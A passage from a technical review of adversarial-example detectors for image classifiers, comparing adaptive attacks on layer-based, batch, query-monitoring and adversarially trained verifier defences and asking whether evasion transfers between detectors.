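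Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. The detection rates may well be correct for those attacks, but they are poor evidence of robustness to others.

One of the detectors had passed an adaptive test that must have been too weak. On MNIST, the test allowed perturbations of length 8.9, which is longer than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could often replace one digit with another, which no detector could recognise as an attack. Yet the detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks while flagging at most 20% of clean digits.

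Some defences have a mathematically proven level of robustness that no stronger attack can reduce. Their results closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and one such detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

The theorem concerns the worst perturbation of a single input. It doesn't apply to detectors that judge a batch of inputs or a series of queries, and it doesn't rule out a detector that catches most transferred examples made by attackers who have never seen the detector.

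### Adaptive tests of recent detectors

#### Layer inconsistency

Yun and colleagues also ran PGD on the classifier's loss and their layer-based detector's score together, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They counted an attack as failed if the classifier still gave the correct label or the detector flagged the image. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, only 20.7% to 23.4% of these attacks failed, depending on λ. The attack that Bryniarski and colleagues designed failed 33.7% of the time, so testing with that attack alone would have made the system look more robust.

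The detector makes the attacker's task harder. On 1,000 images that already fooled the classifier, the gradient for fooling it further usually conflicted with the gradient for lowering the score of one of the detector's two checks (median cosine −0.76). But an attacker who removed the conflicting part of either gradient would still keep about 65% of its length.

With an adversarially trained classifier, the system withstood over 93% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. As a rough check, if this figure holds, Tramèr's theorem implies that there is a slow classifier that is robust at 4/255 on about 88% of the images the network normally gets right, after allowing for false alarms. If the network classifies 85% of clean images correctly, that is about 75% of all images, just below the best known classifier in Tramèr's comparison. The result is therefore possible but very good, and a stronger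 attack might lower it. Yun and colleagues say they have yet to test stronger optimisation and repeated restarts.

The test was strong enough to show that the detector provides little protection by itself, but not that the combined system is robust.

#### Batch testing

Zhou and colleagues adapted PGD to make batches of adversarial images look statistically normal to USAD. The table shows how often each test flagged CIFAR-10 batches at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

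| Test | 10 images, ordinary PGD (%) | 10 images, adaptive (%) | 50 images, ordinary PGD (%) | 50 images, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100 | 19 | 100 | 61 |
| Noise only | 49 | 39 | 100 | 91 |
| USAD (both) | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |

The 82% result for USAD may be too high. If an attack suppressed the spread as well as the dedicated attack did, USAD would depend mostly on the noise measure, which flags only 49% of ordinary PGD batches of ten. Combining two weak signals can help, but the attack on the combined test may also have been poorly optimised.

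All the images in these batches were adversarial. When most of a batch is clean, USAD depends mainly on the spread measure, which an adaptive attack weakens most. USAD could therefore do much worse when an adaptive attacker's images are mixed with ordinary traffic.

#### Query monitoring

Lee and colleagues tested their query monitor against OARS, an existing adaptive method that probes a monitor to learn how different successive queries must be to avoid detection. They combined OARS with two query-based attacks and tried each combination on 20 images from CIFAR-10 and 20 from ImageNet. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, although these attacks normally need about 20,000 to 35,000 on an unprotected model.

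On ImageNet, the same attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of images against the older monitor Blacklight, so the new system is probably harder to evade. But on CIFAR-10 they also failed every time against Blacklight, so that result doesn't show which monitor is better. With only 20 images, a true success rate of up to about 14% could still produce no successes. Lee and colleagues also write that OARS produces adversarial examples, but only with a lot of noise, which doesn't match the 0% success rate in their results.

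The test covered only the stage that groups similar queries. It didn't include an attacker who also tries to hide the gradual drift in the classifier's answers, which the second stage is meant to detect. Lee and colleagues designed a new attack specifically for Blacklight's fingerprints but tested their own system with an existing method, so the test wasn't a full adaptive evaluation.

#### Training on adaptive attacks

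A defender can also train the detector on adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. Sokerin and colleagues, by contrast, trained their discriminator only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far apply the idea to a copy of the classifier, which they call the verifier. They repeatedly generate images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, then train the verifier to recover the original label. They also use "signatures", patterns of internal activity typical of each class, to make the training attacks resemble genuine members of the wrong class. After training, the system flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability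 to the classifier's answer.

Detection under adaptive attack depends almost entirely on adaptive training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left this training out on CIFAR-10, the AUC under an adaptive PGD attack fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, which means the detector scored nearly every adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean ones. The bypass rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the detector accepts, rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

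The signatures made detection slightly worse. Without them, the average bypass rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, although the verifier then classified clean images less accurately.

The next table gives average bypass rates for the full system, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of clean images.

| Adaptive attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | SVHN (%) | STL-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
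| AutoAttack followed by adaptive PGD, 8/255 | 57.1 | 56.0 | 51.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner style, length up to 3.0 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |

This is an improvement on four simpler detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, each of which missed at least 97% of adaptive PGD examples. But more than half still got past the verifier. The first two rows agree, but this is weak evidence that other attacks would do no better, because both attacks end with the same kind of optimisation. The attacks were also targeted, and an untargeted attacker could pick whichever wrong label the verifier catches least often.

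Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat the last row as a failure to generalise to another type of perturbation, but its budget may also be larger. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, well below 3.0. The same change to a full-size STL-10 image (96 × 96 pixels) would give a length of 5.2, which could explain why the third attack does worse on STL-10.

The test is still informative because the attack targets the detector directly and the reported failure rate is high. The PGD results imply robustness on at most about 45% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, so by Tramèr's theorem they don't require a breakthrough in classification.

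### Does evading one detector help to evade another?

Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who had no access to the defender's detector. On MNIST, they gave the attacker and the defender separate training data for the same type of detector.

| Detector | Unknown to the attacker | Success (%) | Success with a larger perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Classifier and detector | 98 | not reported |
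| Network that reads inner layers | Detector only | 84 | 98 (28% longer) |
| Dropout | Classifier and detector | 90 | 98 (15% longer) |

Against the density detector, an attacker with a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access. Adversarial examples that evade one detector therefore tend to evade others of the same type, at least on digits, and keeping a detector's parameters secret adds little protection.

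Transfer attacks needed much longer perturbations, mostly to fool the classifier rather than to evade the detector. Against the extra-class detector, their average length was 5.3, compared with 2.26 when the attacker had full access. Transferring to an unprotected classifier required 5.1, so evading the unseen detector added only about 4%. On CIFAR-10, evading the dropout detector required perturbations about five times the usual length, but transfer alone required about four times. An attacker whose perturbations are long enough to transfer may therefore need to lengthen them relatively little to evade such a detector.

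There is less evidence for detectors of different types. He and colleagues report that adaptive examples transferred across several of the detection methods they studied, and suggest this is one reason combining detectors helped so little. Kim and colleagues' attack on time series also became harder to detect, even though it didn't use the detector's gradients.

Attacks should transfer poorly between two detectors whose gradients are perpendicular, because a small change that lowers one score has almost no effect on the other. Yun and colleagues' detector has two checks, one on the network's inner layers and one on its output, and they found that the checks' gradients were roughly perpendicular, with a median cosine of −0.05. An example made to evade only one check would therefore be little better at evading the other, even though both checks use the same network. An attacker who knew about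 both checks could still include both in the attack's objective, as Yun and colleagues did.

A defender might therefore gain more from keeping the type of detector secret than from keeping its parameters secret. The size of the difference is uncertain because the most direct measurements date from 2017 and mostly use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner themselves warn that results on MNIST may not hold even for CIFAR-10.
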